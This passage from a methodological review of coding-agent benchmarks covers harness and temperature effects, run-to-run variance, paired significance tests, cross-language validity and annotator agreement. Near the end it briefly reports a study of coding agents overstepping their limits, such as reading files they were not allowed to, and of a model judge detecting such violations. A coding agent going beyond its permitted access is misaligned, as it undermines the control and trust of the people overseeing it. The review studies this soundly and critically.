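Two other 2026 comparisons also found that the harness had a small effect on average. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, though one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the harnesses. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) had agents speed up existing software in 65 tasks. Changing the model moved the average score by up to 12.7 points, while changing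 the harness moved it by about 3, which wasn't statistically significant.

These effects are much smaller than the range of 29% to 70% for a DeepSeek model in the RACE-Bench experiment described earlier. That experiment included AutoCodeRover, an older research harness, whereas Liu and Han chose three harnesses in everyday use. The harness also matters more when the model has little context, the text it can take into account at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. Having the harness shorten old tool results and respond when the model repeated itself or stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

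The position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that leaderboards record the model, harness version, environment and dataset version for every entry. Given the evidence above, they should also record the time, memory and processor limits.

### Reasoning effort, token limits and temperature

More reasoning effort usually raises a score, but not for every model or task. Sun and colleagues varied only the effort setting for eight models. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had previously solved, lowering its total from 76 to 73 out of 89. This drop is not good evidence that more effort made the model worse, because each task ran only once per setting and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. In a further test with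 four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

The best setting may also differ between models. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train other models, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max scored 19.7 at medium effort and 17.2 at high, while GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high. But the 19.7 has a reported margin of 8.3 points, so only the GPT-5.3 Codex result is very informative.

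Effort labels aren't comparable between companies. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3 stops reasoning when it reaches a token budget, while Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding one. In the Terminal-Bench audit, the Claude models ran at "high" and the OpenAI models at "xhigh", which affects comparisons between the companies but not between benchmark versions. Leaving every model at its default doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.2 defaults to no reasoning.

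Token limits can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), the share of solved tasks rose from 63.0% under the tightest cap to 82.4% under the loosest, so evaluators should report a tight cap next to the score. Telling the agent about an enforced cap had no more effect than adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that the model DeepSWE-preview (no relation to the DeepSWE benchmark) solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. For Mistral's Devstral-2, scores at temperatures of 0.2 and 0 differed by 0.3 percentage points, well within the variation expected by chance. Setting every model to 0 for consistency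 could therefore disadvantage some of them.

Setting the temperature to 0 wouldn't make the results repeatable. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Different hardware can change that order, and a tiny difference is enough to change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 with different types and numbers of graphics processors and different batch sizes. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. With more precise arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

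### Speed benchmarks

Some benchmarks score how fast a program runs as well as whether it works. A program's running time changes with the processor, the contents of the memory cache and whatever else the computer is doing, and this noise directly affects the score.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested the reference patches that three such benchmarks provide for speeding up existing projects. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, then checked whether all 12 runs were faster than the original code and whether all 12 met the benchmark's own standard for including a task.

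| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's standard in all 12 | Median change in running time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0 |

SWE-Perf had the least timing noise of the three, but most of its reference patches barely change the running time, so even a little noise can turn a gain into a loss. Passing all 12 replays is also demanding. A patch with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard in each replay would pass all 12 only 28% of the time. Most of the GSO patches that didn't pass all 12 were still faster in every replay, so GSO's low count doesn't mean they are useless.

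The scoring rule is another source of disagreement. Eight agents appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which order 9 of the 28 pairs differently. SWE-fficiency's rule gives so much weight to small speedups that an agent's ten worst tasks can determine 58.5% to 82.8% of its score.

Benchmarks of single functions have a similar problem. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,538 tasks from four of them, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. Two of the benchmarks time each program only once. When Le and colleagues ran each solution 30 times and applied a significance test, only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster. Even that count may be too high, because at their threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would produce roughly 38 to 77 such results if no solution were really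 faster.

To find out why, the researchers read 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement. One only reordered the program's conditions. The other 209 had a plausible improvement, but the tests were too easy to reveal it. A better sorting method, for example, saves almost no time on a list of four items. Repeating the measurement reduces noise, but it can't reveal an improvement that the test never uses. When language models wrote more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 such tasks showed a significant difference.

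### Sixty thousand runs of SWE-bench Verified

Pass-or-fail scores also change between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, a total of 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts.

The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and a typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce this variation. From a single run, a researcher could easily have reported an improvement of 2 or 3 points for the weaker of two similar settings.

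Small differences early in an attempt can lead to different outcomes. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The run that searched a single file put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other solved the task.

The average score also does not show how consistent a model is. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per run on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is relevant to a developer who can check several attempts and keep the best, and the 15.5% figure to someone who needs the agent to work every time.

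These models scored between 16% and 64%, well below today's best models. Variation between runs must shrink as a model's score approaches 100%. If a model averages 95% on 500 tasks and its attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score between runs can't exceed 1.0 point. The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points therefore shouldn't be applied to the newest models.

### Variation between tasks and variation between runs

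Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks in one run. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task we care about, the standard error of the score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

That is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this error into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks, since another set of 500 might have been easier. The other comes from the run, since the model might have solved different tasks on another attempt. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. Three models can all average 80% and still divide the error very differently:

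| Model | Error from runs (points) | Error from tasks (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 400 tasks | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Always solves 300 and has a 50% chance on the other 200 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Repeating the benchmark reveals and reduces only the error caused by variation between runs. The first model would score 80% every time, so its score would look perfectly precise, but a different set of tasks could easily give 78% or 82%. For the second model, averaging ten runs would reduce the total error from 1.8 to 1.2 points, but more runs could never reduce it below 1.1.

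The error from runs is enough for a claim about these particular 500 tasks, but a claim about software repair in general also requires the error from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for using only the error from runs in its confidence intervals. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, lists margins for version 4.0 that also reflect only variation between runs. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a single run that scores 66% has a total standard error of 5.8 points. On version 4.1, Snorkel AI lists the leading agent at 71.2% and the next two at 65.8%. If version 4.1 still has 66 tasks, that lead is between three and four tasks.

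The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to correct the standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also grouped, since they come from only 12 projects, and a model's skill with Django may raise its score on all the Django tasks. If the projects were equally large and results within a project had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would rise from 1.8 to about 3.1 points.

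### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The difference between two models' scores can be more precise than either score if both models attempt the same tasks. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and much of this shared effect cancels out in the difference. Researchers lose this advantage if they compare only the total scores and not the results on each task.

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a lead of 3 points. As in McNemar's test, let b be the number of tasks that only A solves and c the number that only B solves. The standard error of the lead is then:

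√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

| Method | Standard error of the lead (points) | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Paired, with b = 48 and c = 33 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Paired, with b = 25 and c = 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The last number in a row must be at least 1.96 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the bottom row meets this standard, even though every row has the same pair of scores. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each task along with the total.

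Wang found that, with one run per task, most pairs of models resemble the middle row. Pairing helps but leaves the error from runs, which averaging several runs reduces. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 tasks. If researchers compare the totals from one run, one model needs a lead of 11 points to be convincingly better. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

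The number of runs needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect, the number of runs for each model is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between models at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per model, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per model. The result would apply only to those 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out the error from the choice of tasks.

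## Do results in one language hold for others?

Most of the tasks discussed so far are in Python, including all of those in CRUXEval, HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified. External validity therefore depends partly on whether a result in Python would also hold in Java or Rust. Researchers have tested this directly, but a gap in results can easily come from differences between the tasks rather than the languages.

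### Why so many benchmarks use Python

Python is the dominant language in more than 95% of code-generation benchmarks, according to earlier work cited in *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024). This is partly because new benchmarks often build on older ones and because Python projects are relatively easy to install and test automatically. C and C++ need extra work, as *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes. The evaluation software must recompile the project after every patch, or the tests will run on the old program. Projects also use different test tools, which report results in different formats.

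Languages differ in ways that change what a task measures. For example, the expression `"5" + 1` adds a number to a piece of text. Python raises a type error when it runs that line, JavaScript returns the text "51", and Rust's compiler rejects the program, so there is no run to predict. Predicting exceptions in Python therefore has no exact counterpart in Rust, where the nearest equivalent is predicting what the compiler will reject.

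Integer arithmetic also differs between languages. Python's integers can grow as large as memory allows, but adding 1 to the largest `int` in Java gives a large negative number. Models' training data also contains much more code in some languages than in others.

### The same tasks in several languages

Researchers can translate one set of tasks into every language they test, so a difference in scores can't come from one language having harder problems. But the translated code may look like Python written in another language's syntax, which few developers would write.

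Xu and colleagues translated CRUXEval's 800 Python functions into 18 other languages. Language models wrote the translations and corrected them when they failed the tests. Some functions needed simpler types. For example, a list that mixed text and numbers became a list of text if the function still worked the same way. The final comparison uses 500 functions that exist in all 19 languages. These are the output-prediction scores of three of the 24 models:

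| Model | Python (%) | Java (%) | C++ (%) | Rust (%) | Lowest and highest of 19 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.8–77.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 58.8–68.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.2 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 54.6 | 43.2–57.8 |

Python was not the best language for any of the three models. GPT-4o's scores span 6.8 points, from Racket to JavaScript. If its results in each language were independent, chance alone would produce a range of about 7 points among 19 equally hard languages. But the results aren't independent, because the tasks are the same in every language, so some of this small range probably reflects real differences between languages.

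GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score in Java is more likely due to the form of its answers, or how the scoring program parsed them, than to a poor understanding of Java. A model that understood Java poorly should also have done badly on input prediction, but Java was its second-best language there, at 55.4%.

The selection of tasks probably makes the languages look more alike than they are. At first, only 333 functions had a working translation in every language. GPT-4o and some manual repairs brought the total to 500. The 300 functions left out were hard to translate, possibly because they rely on features that work differently in other languages.

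These models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have since scored about 99% on the Python originals, so repeating the experiment with current models would leave little room for a gap. Any gap could also come from the models having memorized the Python versions, which have been public longer and in more places than the translations.

### Does sensitivity to the prompt carry over?

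A finding about robustness might hold in other programming languages even if the scores don't. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) tested this in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, using 164 function-writing tasks in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They left out Python because an earlier study, ReCode, had covered it. They altered the prompts in 29 ways, such as adding typos to the description, rewriting code, and changing function names or line breaks. They made five versions with each alteration.

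Their measure of the damage is:

drop = (P − R)/P

P is the share of tasks a model solves with the original prompt, and R is the share it solves with all five altered versions. Because R is an all-or-nothing measure, it is likely to be lower than P even when the changes are harmless.

All six models got worse in all three languages, so the general finding from Python does carry over. Rabbi and colleagues also rank the languages, with Java the most robust and C++ the most fragile. The averages below, calculated from their results for individual models, don't support a single ranking:

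| What changed | Java (average drop, %) | C++ (average drop, %) | JavaScript (average drop, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 62.2 | 48.7 | 55.0 |
| Function name | 54.0 | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Code in the prompt | 38.0 | 56.5 | 39.5 |
| Layout | 30.0 | 41.7 | 26.3 |

Java is the most fragile language in the top two rows, and C++ is the most fragile in the bottom two. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that changes to code do more harm in C++ and Java because strict type checking means a small mistake stops the program from compiling. That fits C++ but not Java, whose drop for changed code is about the same as JavaScript's.

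For the tests in the bottom two rows, the prompt included roughly the first half of a correct solution, which should help a lot. It raised CodeGen-2B's pass rate from 14% to 56% in Java, but only from 12% to 13% in C++. All six models gained least in C++. The cause may simply be an error in how the researchers cut the C++ solutions or joined the models' answers to them.

Dividing by P also makes weak models look extremely fragile. The smallest model solved about 2% of the Java tasks before the descriptions were altered, so its 88% drop afterward is a loss of three or four tasks. All six models are old and small by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

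Translating the tests also introduced differences. Rabbi and colleagues removed tests that depend on Python's mixed-type lists or very large integers, which made up 2% to 7% of the tests per task. They also corrected 30 to 50 of the reference solutions in each language. Even "the same task" therefore needs some changes before it can run in another language.

### Native tasks from each language

The alternative is to collect tasks that developers originally solved in each language. The code is then natural, but the projects, the difficulty and the tests all change with the language. The multilingual successors of SWE-bench take this approach:

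| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 9, without Python |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2,132 | 8, with Python |
| SWE-PolyBench | 2,110 | Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python |

Kabir, who introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of its tasks, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. Kabir took this as a sign that models had room to improve outside Python. Part of the 20-point gap could instead come from SWE-bench Multilingual having harder tasks, or from models having seen more of SWE-bench Verified in training.

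The gap has nearly closed, whatever caused it. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a figure Anthropic published in November 2026. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified. With scores this close to the maximum, both benchmarks are now too easy to show whether the models are equally good in every language.

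The total also doesn't show how few tasks some languages have. The SWE-bench site lists 43 tasks for Rust but only 12 for C++, so each C++ task accounts for more than eight percentage points of that language's score.

*Multi-SWE-bench* reports that models do well on Python issues but generalise poorly to other languages. Its seven other languages have 1,632 tasks, which leaves 500 for Python, the same number as in SWE-bench Verified. If the Python tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, they were selected differently from the rest. The best score on the 1,632 tasks listed by LLM Stats is 52.7%, by MiniMax M2.7, but the site lists only six models.

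SWE-PolyBench (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 21 projects, has 1,017 JavaScript tasks but only 165 in Java and 199 in Python. Its overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on JavaScript and TypeScript.

### One collection method, five languages

Badertdinov and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison of native tasks. They collected tasks in 20 languages with one automated method, then randomly chose 60 in each of five languages. Seven models attempted every task three times in the same harness. Four of them show the pattern:

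| Model | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) | Go (%) | Rust (%) | Scala (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1 | 26.7 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 19.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 17.2 | 24.4 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 12.2 | 21.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 7.2 |

The seven models average 24.0% on Python and 23.7% on JavaScript, but only 13.2% on Go. Go is a well-known language, and it supplied almost as many tasks to the full collection as Python did. The Go tasks may have been harder or had stricter tests. With only 60 tasks per language, a score near 24% has a standard error of up to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks alone.

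Comparing two models within a language avoids much of this problem, because both attempt the same tasks. Claude leads GLM by 8.9 points in Python and 0.6 in JavaScript, and trails by 2.2 in Go. A Python-only comparison would have overstated Claude's overall lead of 3.9 points. Chance could explain some of the variation, since the 8.9-point lead in Python is only about five tasks.

Other studies also suggest that the choice of tasks matters as much as the language. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) measured how often one type of failure was responsible when agents reached the right code but edited it wrongly. The share was 39.7% on SWE-bench, which is all Python, and 26.4% on the Python tasks in SWE-PolyBench. The shares for Java (36.3%) and JavaScript (42.1%) were both closer to the SWE-bench figure than the share for SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks was.

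Some evidence points to a real advantage for Python. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), models must write a test that reproduces a reported bug. Python was the only language with a success rate above the overall rate in all 12 combinations of model and method. Possible reasons include more Python in the training data and methods designed with Python in mind. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, had a success rate of only 52.5% in C++, though the paper warns that this may be partly due to the C++ tasks themselves.

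*PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026) has 2,590 tasks, ranging from single functions to complete repositories, with all sizes drawn from the same 58 projects. This makes it easier to separate the effect of task size from that of the project. Each language still has its own projects, so the comparison between languages remains confounded by project.

### How much of a gap can difficulty explain?

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of Python tasks and 60% of a set of Rust tasks. A baseline whose ability is known to be equal in both languages solves 70% of the Python tasks and 55% of the Rust tasks. The baseline's 15-point gap must then come from the tasks. Subtracting it from the model's 20-point gap leaves 5 points that could reflect weaker ability in Rust.

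That subtraction assumes that harder tasks cost everyone the same number of points. Other assumptions are just as reasonable:

| Assumed effect of the harder Rust tasks | Model's expected Rust score (%) | Gap left to explain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 15 points | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| Everyone's successes shrink by the same proportion (55/70) | 62.9 | 2.9 |
| Everyone's odds of success shrink by the same factor | 67.7 | 7.7 |
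| Everyone's failures grow by the same proportion (45/30) | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Task difficulty therefore explains between 10 and 17 of the 20 points, depending on the assumption. The remainder is also imprecise. With 200 tasks in each language, the 5-point remainder would have a standard error of about 6.5 points if the tasks the model solves are unrelated to those the baseline solves.

The hardest assumption to justify is that the baseline is equally able in both languages. Another language model is unsuitable because it probably trained on more Python too, so subtracting its performance gap between the languages would remove part of the effect under study. Human programmers who work in both languages are a better choice, but researchers would first have to show that they are equally skilled in each, which requires tasks of equal difficulty.

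Researchers can instead compare tasks of similar difficulty. *Multi-SWE-bench* has three difficulty levels based on human annotation, so a reader could compare easy Python tasks with easy Rust tasks. This works only if the annotators meant the same thing by "easy" in both languages. Researchers could also test models on both translated and native tasks. A gap that appears in both is more likely to be caused by the language, since the two designs have different weaknesses.

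### Instructions in languages other than English

"Multilingual" in the names of these benchmarks refers to programming languages. A good Rust score doesn't show whether a model can follow a request written in Hindi or Swahili. HumanEval-XL, a 2024 benchmark, poses 80 tasks in 23 natural languages and 12 programming languages, so researchers can change the language of the request while keeping the required program and its tests the same.

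A lower score in Swahili could mean that the model understands Swahili less well or that the translation lost a detail. One check is to translate the Swahili tasks back into English and test the model on those. Suppose it solves 80% of the original English tasks, 70% of the Swahili ones and 79% of the ones translated back. Then the translation into Swahili probably lost little, and most of the gap probably comes from how the model handles Swahili. If the last figure were 71%, the translation into Swahili would be the most likely cause, although the translation back into English could also have introduced the errors.

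Rabbi and colleagues translated task descriptions into another language and back as one of their ten changes to the descriptions. The models always received English text, so this tested paraphrasing rather than working in another language.

Translated benchmarks leave out some of the complications of real requests. For example, a developer may write in Hindi but keep the function names and error messages in English. A fully translated prompt represents such a request poorly, and translating the function names could make a correct solution fail the tests.

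### Is a Python-only study sound if it claims only Python?

A study can be sound without covering a second language. Using one language removes a source of confounding, and a poor second set of tasks may add little. Halim and colleagues, for example, had good reason to leave out the Java half of CoderEval. They wanted to compare tasks by how much they depend on surrounding code, but one Java category had only one task and another had only five.

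They also mention a small pilot that found no substantial difference in reasoning behaviour between Java and Python. This mildly supports a broader claim about how models reason, but they don't report the pilot's size, and pass rates could still differ between the two languages even if the reasoning is similar.

A claim based on Python results has to stay limited to Python throughout the paper, including the title and abstract, where "Python" easily becomes "code". Even "Python" can be too broad. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that one project, Django, supplies nearly half of that benchmark's tasks and that five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and human reviewers judged that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix.

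Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories. A more cautious conclusion would cover only popular, public Python repositories. A company with a private Python project may learn less from such a score than a Django developer would, even though both work in the language the benchmark tests.

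## How far can human labels be trusted?

Software can check whether a patch passes its tests, but people have to decide whether those tests are fair, whether an explanation makes sense and why a model failed. These decisions, called labels, can be wrong, although researchers often treat them as the correct answers. The statistics that papers report about labels are also easy to misread.

### Where people enter the measurement

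People screen tasks before a benchmark's release, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified. If they miss a faulty task, it can distort the score of every model later tested on the benchmark.

People also judge models' reasoning. For example, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's figures for flawed reasoning came entirely from experts' labels, so stricter experts would have produced higher figures for the same explanations.

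Researchers also use human labels to sort failures by cause. Le and colleagues read 308 pairs of programs to find out why the supposedly faster version in each pair wasn't faster. Mistakes in these labels don't change the scores, but they can lead researchers to propose the wrong fix.

Finally, when a language model does the labelling, people check it by labelling a small sample themselves and comparing the two sets of labels. The model then labels everything else, so a mistaken definition in the sample can spread to the whole dataset.

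### Double annotation, step by step

Double annotation starts with written definitions. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* give four severity levels for each kind of fault, with an example task for each level. Annotators also had to explain their choices in at least 100 characters.

The annotators then run a pilot, in which they label a few items, compare their labels and rewrite any definition they understood differently. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders labelled the same 30 items. At least four of the eight fields fell short of the required kappa of 0.60. After the coders revised the definitions, all eight passed, though two passed on raw agreement instead of kappa because most items had the same label.

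Thirty items are too few for a strict threshold. Two fields each had 90% agreement, but one failed in the first round with a kappa of 0.526 and the other passed in the second round with a kappa of 0.609. The published rates imply that the coders disagreed about three items in each field. They agreed that the rarer label applied to two items in the field that failed and three in the field that passed, so the two results differed by a single item.

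After the pilot, the annotators label the main set without seeing each other's work. Researchers should calculate agreement before the annotators discuss their labels, because discussion removes the disagreements being measured. The annotators then settle their differences, often with the help of an adjudicator.

In the study by Halim and colleagues, two annotators developed categories on 725 reasoning traces, discussing disagreements as they went, and then labelled another 425 independently. The reported kappa of 0.7054 measures their agreement on those 425. The annotators could mark a trace as "Pending" if no category fitted, which led them to add a category for style checks. An arbitrator settled the remaining conflicts afterwards.

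The last step is to publish the original labels as well as the final ones. OpenAI did this for its 2024 review, so other researchers can apply a stricter or more lenient standard without repeating the labeling.

### One hundred traces and three coefficients

Suppose annotators A and B label 100 reasoning traces as sound or flawed:

| | B says sound | B says flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says sound | 80 | 8 | 88 |
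| A says flawed | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 traces, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by chance, because two people who say "sound" most of the time will often agree even if they never read the traces. The usual correction is:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate Pₑ.

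Cohen's kappa assumes that each annotator would guess "sound" as often as they actually said it. Chance agreement is then 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78, and kappa is about 0.31. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient assumes that annotators would guess each label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is then 0.50 and the coefficient is 0.70. Gwet's AC1 has a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes dominant, and its value here is 0.81.

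*Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* warns that coefficients that define chance agreement differently can lead to different conclusions. On a widely used scale, these three values would count as "fair", "substantial" and "almost perfect", although they all come from the same 100 pairs of labels. The scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes it as inappropriate for AC1.

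Kappa is low here because the "flawed" label is rare. If A and B had agreed on 45 sound traces and 40 flawed ones, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.85 but kappa would be 0.70. Statisticians call this a paradox, but the low value is still informative. Of the 20 traces that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only five. The other 80 of the 85 agreements are on traces that neither flagged.

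How much this matters depends on what a paper claims. Annotator A found 12% of the traces flawed and annotator B found 13%, so a paper that reports only the overall share would get nearly the same result from either. The same labels would be a poor basis for saying which traces are flawed, or for testing software meant to find them.

A kappa reported alone also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. With 100 traces, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.31 runs from about 0.05 to 0.58.

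### When one label hardly occurs

More extreme cases occur in real annotation projects. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's labels for 25 reasoning traces. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they judged nearly every label "correct".

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on several ways in which coding agents overstep their limits. For Gemini 3 Flash, kappa was 0.85 on reading files but about zero on two rare kinds of violation. The judge's average kappa of 0.30 describes none of these results well. The near-zero values are weak evidence that the judge is bad at finding rare violations, because the sample contained too few of them.

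Researchers can publish the full table of labels and report agreement on each label separately, instead of switching to a coefficient with a higher value, which doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, B confirmed only five of A's 12 "flawed" labels but 80 of A's 88 "sound" ones. Researchers can also deliberately include more suspicious traces in the sample, though the resulting kappa applies to that sample and not to traces in general.

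### What five studies report

| Study | Annotators | Items with more than one reading | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Two of the authors | All 308 tasks | Cohen's kappa 0.93 |
| Halim and colleagues | Two programmers | 425 traces | Cohen's kappa 0.71 |
| Bean and colleagues | 29 experts | 46 of 445 papers | Brennan–Prediger 0.524 |
| Xue and colleagues | 21 graduate students | Traces from 100 tasks | Intraclass correlation 0.86 to 0.93 |
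| Eun | One investigator | None | None |

These figures can't be ranked. Le and colleagues call 0.93 the "final" kappa and mention several meetings to resolve inconsistencies, so discussion may already have removed some disagreements. They also asked a fairly concrete question, whether the second program contains a change that should make it faster. The work took about 1,200 person-hours, or almost four hours per task.

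Bean and colleagues averaged their coefficient over 30 questions about each paper. A coefficient of 0.524 corresponds to 76% raw agreement on a question with two possible answers and 64% on one with four. Cohen's kappa would probably be lower on questions where most papers get the same answer. This level of agreement leaves the review's percentages fairly uncertain, since most papers had only one full reading.

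Xue and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, which suits numerical ratings. Their version measures the reliability of the average of three raters, and averaging removes some individual error. When converted to the reliability of a single rater, the values fall from 0.93 to 0.81 for efficiency, from 0.93 to 0.83 for logic and from 0.86 to 0.68 for completeness. The students had about ten minutes of training and spent 12 to 15 minutes on each task, which included traces from six models, so they spent little more than two minutes per trace.

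The number of ratings is also unclear. The paper reports that each of the 21 students rated 10 tasks and that each task was rated by three students. The first figure gives 210 ratings, but 100 tasks with three ratings each would require 300.

In *Beyond Surface Metrics*, Eun (2026) labelled what each of 944 benchmark tasks requires, such as keeping existing data intact. Eun labelled the tasks alone and acknowledges making no claim about agreement between labellers. Every label comes with a quotation from the task, so others can easily check it. Eun's scripts confirmed that the quotations were exact, but not that they justified the labels.

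A second coder would have been especially useful because inconsistent labelling could produce the study's main result. Among 1,177 pairs of tasks with the same type and similar size, 57.4% had no requirement in common. If a coder labels similar tasks differently on different days, these pairs will look more different than they are. About three-quarters of the Java tasks had only one requirement, so a single wrong label could make a pair appear to have no requirement in common.

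### Expertise and blinding

Adding annotators doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) used one annotator to judge whether models' plans for solving contest problems were correct. The annotator was a medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics and had reached the world finals of a major university contest. Few people are qualified for this work, and one plan can take several hours to label. Using a single expert was reasonable for 22 plans, but with only one annotator the study can't estimate how often another expert would disagree.

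Blinding means hiding information that could influence a label. Hadhoud and colleagues didn't tell their annotator which model had written each plan. Xue and colleagues replaced the models' names with labels such as "model1", but showed the six traces for each task together. If each model kept the same label across tasks, a student could have come to expect good work from a particular model.

Knowing the solution can also influence an annotator's label. The instructions for SWE-bench Verified told annotators to study the original pull request, then judge whether the issue was clear by imagining they were an engineer who had only the issue text. A vague issue can easily seem clear to someone who has just read the solution. It would be better to collect and lock the judgement about the issue before showing the solution.

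Annotators may also know what the researchers hope to find. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, every annotator was also an author. This is common because authors understand the definitions and cost nothing extra, but outside annotators would provide a stronger test of the labels.

### Three reviewers can miss the same fault

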